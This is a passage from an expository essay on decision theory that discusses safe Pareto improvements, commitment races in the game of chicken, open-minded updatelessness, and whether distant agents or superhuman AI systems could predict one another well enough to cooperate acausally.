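| What the two countries write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
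|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One writes "navy" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 where their formula gives −4, which is also the expected payoff from an even chance of war or shared control.) Since the scaling leaves the strategic situation unchanged, they assume that each country will write down what it would otherwise have done. Then neither country is worse off in any of the four possible outcomes, and neither has had to reveal how tough it meant to be.

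If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can also make promises that depend on it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such promises can guarantee an improvement whenever removing clearly inferior strategies from the original game still leaves an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. All these schemes need someone who can see what the players finally do, so they can't help civilisations that will never observe each other.

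### The race to commit first

The seaway dispute is a version of *chicken*, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still steer.

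In a game of chicken, a driver whose opponent can predict her can commit to going straight without throwing out her steering wheel. If he foresees that she will keep going whatever he does, he swerves. She therefore wants to settle on that policy before she learns anything about him that might persuade her to give way. If he reasons the same way, they are in a *commitment race*, in which both may commit before they have thought carefully.

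Suppose each of two drivers thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already committed to driving straight, and a 90 per cent chance that the other will predict her policy and swerve. Her expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 if she commits and −1 if she swerves. Both drivers therefore commit, and both get −10. Each chose the best policy given her prior, and neither changed it in response to what she later learned.

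Martín Soto, who has written about the limits of updatelessness, argues that this difficulty is fundamental. An agent who acts on new information can avoid the crash, but an opponent who foresees this can exploit her by committing first. If she ignores new information, she is harder to exploit but can't benefit from it.

Updateless agents don't have to avoid learning, because they can plan in advance to use some facts and ignore others. Soto accepts this but replies that they must make the plan before they know the facts, and that no rule for choosing which facts to use works for every agent regardless of her prior. An agent who decides after seeing the facts has already been influenced by them, while one who decides beforehand relies on a prior that may be wrong or may differ from her opponent's. He also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because becoming smarter helps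 an agent beat a fixed opponent but not a copy of herself.

*Boomerang*, an online proposal for resolving some of these races, would impose a delay before any commitment became binding. Each participant could then confirm or withdraw her commitment, depending on what the others had decided. This would give both drivers a chance to avoid the crash. But a delay alone could move the race to the final decision, and the protocol helps only if both sides adopt it.

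### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

A prior can also omit something important. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay on agents whose awareness grows, discusses what an updateless agent should do when this happens. In its version of chicken, a predictor moves first and the agent sees his move before choosing her own. She has only imagined a normal predictor, who swerves if he foresees that she would keep going, so she plans to keep going. When he keeps going too, it occurs to her for the first time that he may be "crazy", meaning he never swerves, whatever he predicts.

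An agent who ignored the new possibility would carry out her plan and crash. The essay recommends that she ask what prior she should have started with, given everything she can now imagine, and follow the policy that would have been best under it. She remains updateless because she uses his move only to recognize a possibility that her original prior should have included, not as evidence about which kind of predictor he is.

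If the predictor is crazy with probability c, the payoffs above make a policy of keeping going worth 1 − 11c on average. A policy of swerving when he keeps going is worth −1, because a normal predictor foresees it and keeps going, as a crazy one does. The open-minded agent therefore keeps going if c is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent, and swerves if c is higher. At 30 per cent, her payoff is −1 if she swerves and averages −2.3 if she keeps going.

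But a normal predictor can take advantage of this, because he knows that if he keeps going, the possibility of a crazy predictor will occur to her and she will swerve. She then gets −1, whereas an agent who stuck to the old plan would have got 1. The essay also defines a more cautious version of open-mindedness, in which the agent keeps her old plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable. At 30 per cent, that caution lowers her average by 1.3. The essay shows that no rule can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and it favours the version that is sometimes exploitable.

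This seems the better choice, since an agent who can't revise her plan may be harmed by possibilities she overlooked when she made it. It doesn't answer Soto's objection, though, because two open-minded agents can still choose different priors and crash. The essay leaves open how to choose those priors. Treating both kinds of predictor as equally likely would make c 50 per cent, while studying how such predictors come to exist might give a much lower figure. One popular rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, but it doesn't determine the probability of the new one. Critics add that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

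### Whether anyone can predict a distant agent

All of this may matter little if distant agents can't predict each other well. Suppose an agent in the two-cost example faces a partner who helps only those he expects always to help, and who predicts correctly with probability a. Always helping gives her 3a − 1.5 on average, and never helping gives her 3(1 − a), so helping is the better policy only if a is above 75 per cent. The threshold in the hitchhiker example was barely above 50 per cent, and the driver there could see the hitchhiker.

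The agents' reasoning may also be circular. Treutlein explains that each agent has to work out what the other would do, given her own choice, while the other tries to work out the same about her. She can't settle her beliefs about him before choosing, because how she chooses affects what those beliefs should be. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connects this circularity with his doubts that such cooperation has practical implications for humans. Treutlein thinks trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, though humans might manage cooperation that relies on similar reasoning.

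Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replies that nobody needs to simulate a particular partner. If two civilisations simulate each other, the simulations may never end, but a finite argument or proof about how both reason can avoid the regress. He also thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on trades between pairs. An agent can ask which norms a great many reflective agents would support, instead of guessing what one distant civilisation wants. His example is respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home without consent. He calls this *acausal normalcy* and regards much of moral philosophy as a rough attempt at it.

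Critch's proposal makes prediction easier, because a widely shared norm is easier to guess than one stranger's tastes. But human ideas about morality may reflect human history more than anything distant agents have in common. One critic imagines that most civilisations might, for reasons unknown to us, hate logarithmic spirals. The critic also points out that searching for proofs is often impractical and that the known results cover only very simple games. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically.

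In the two-cost example, a natural norm is to help whenever help is worth more than it costs. If agents with either cost reached this norm by the same argument, the choice of an agent with a cost of 2 would also be evidence about the choices of counterparts with a cost of 1, and m might well exceed 1/3. But an agent who already knows that her cost is 2 may prefer a norm that excuses agents with high costs. If the others expect agents like her to make that exception, she gains nothing by helping.
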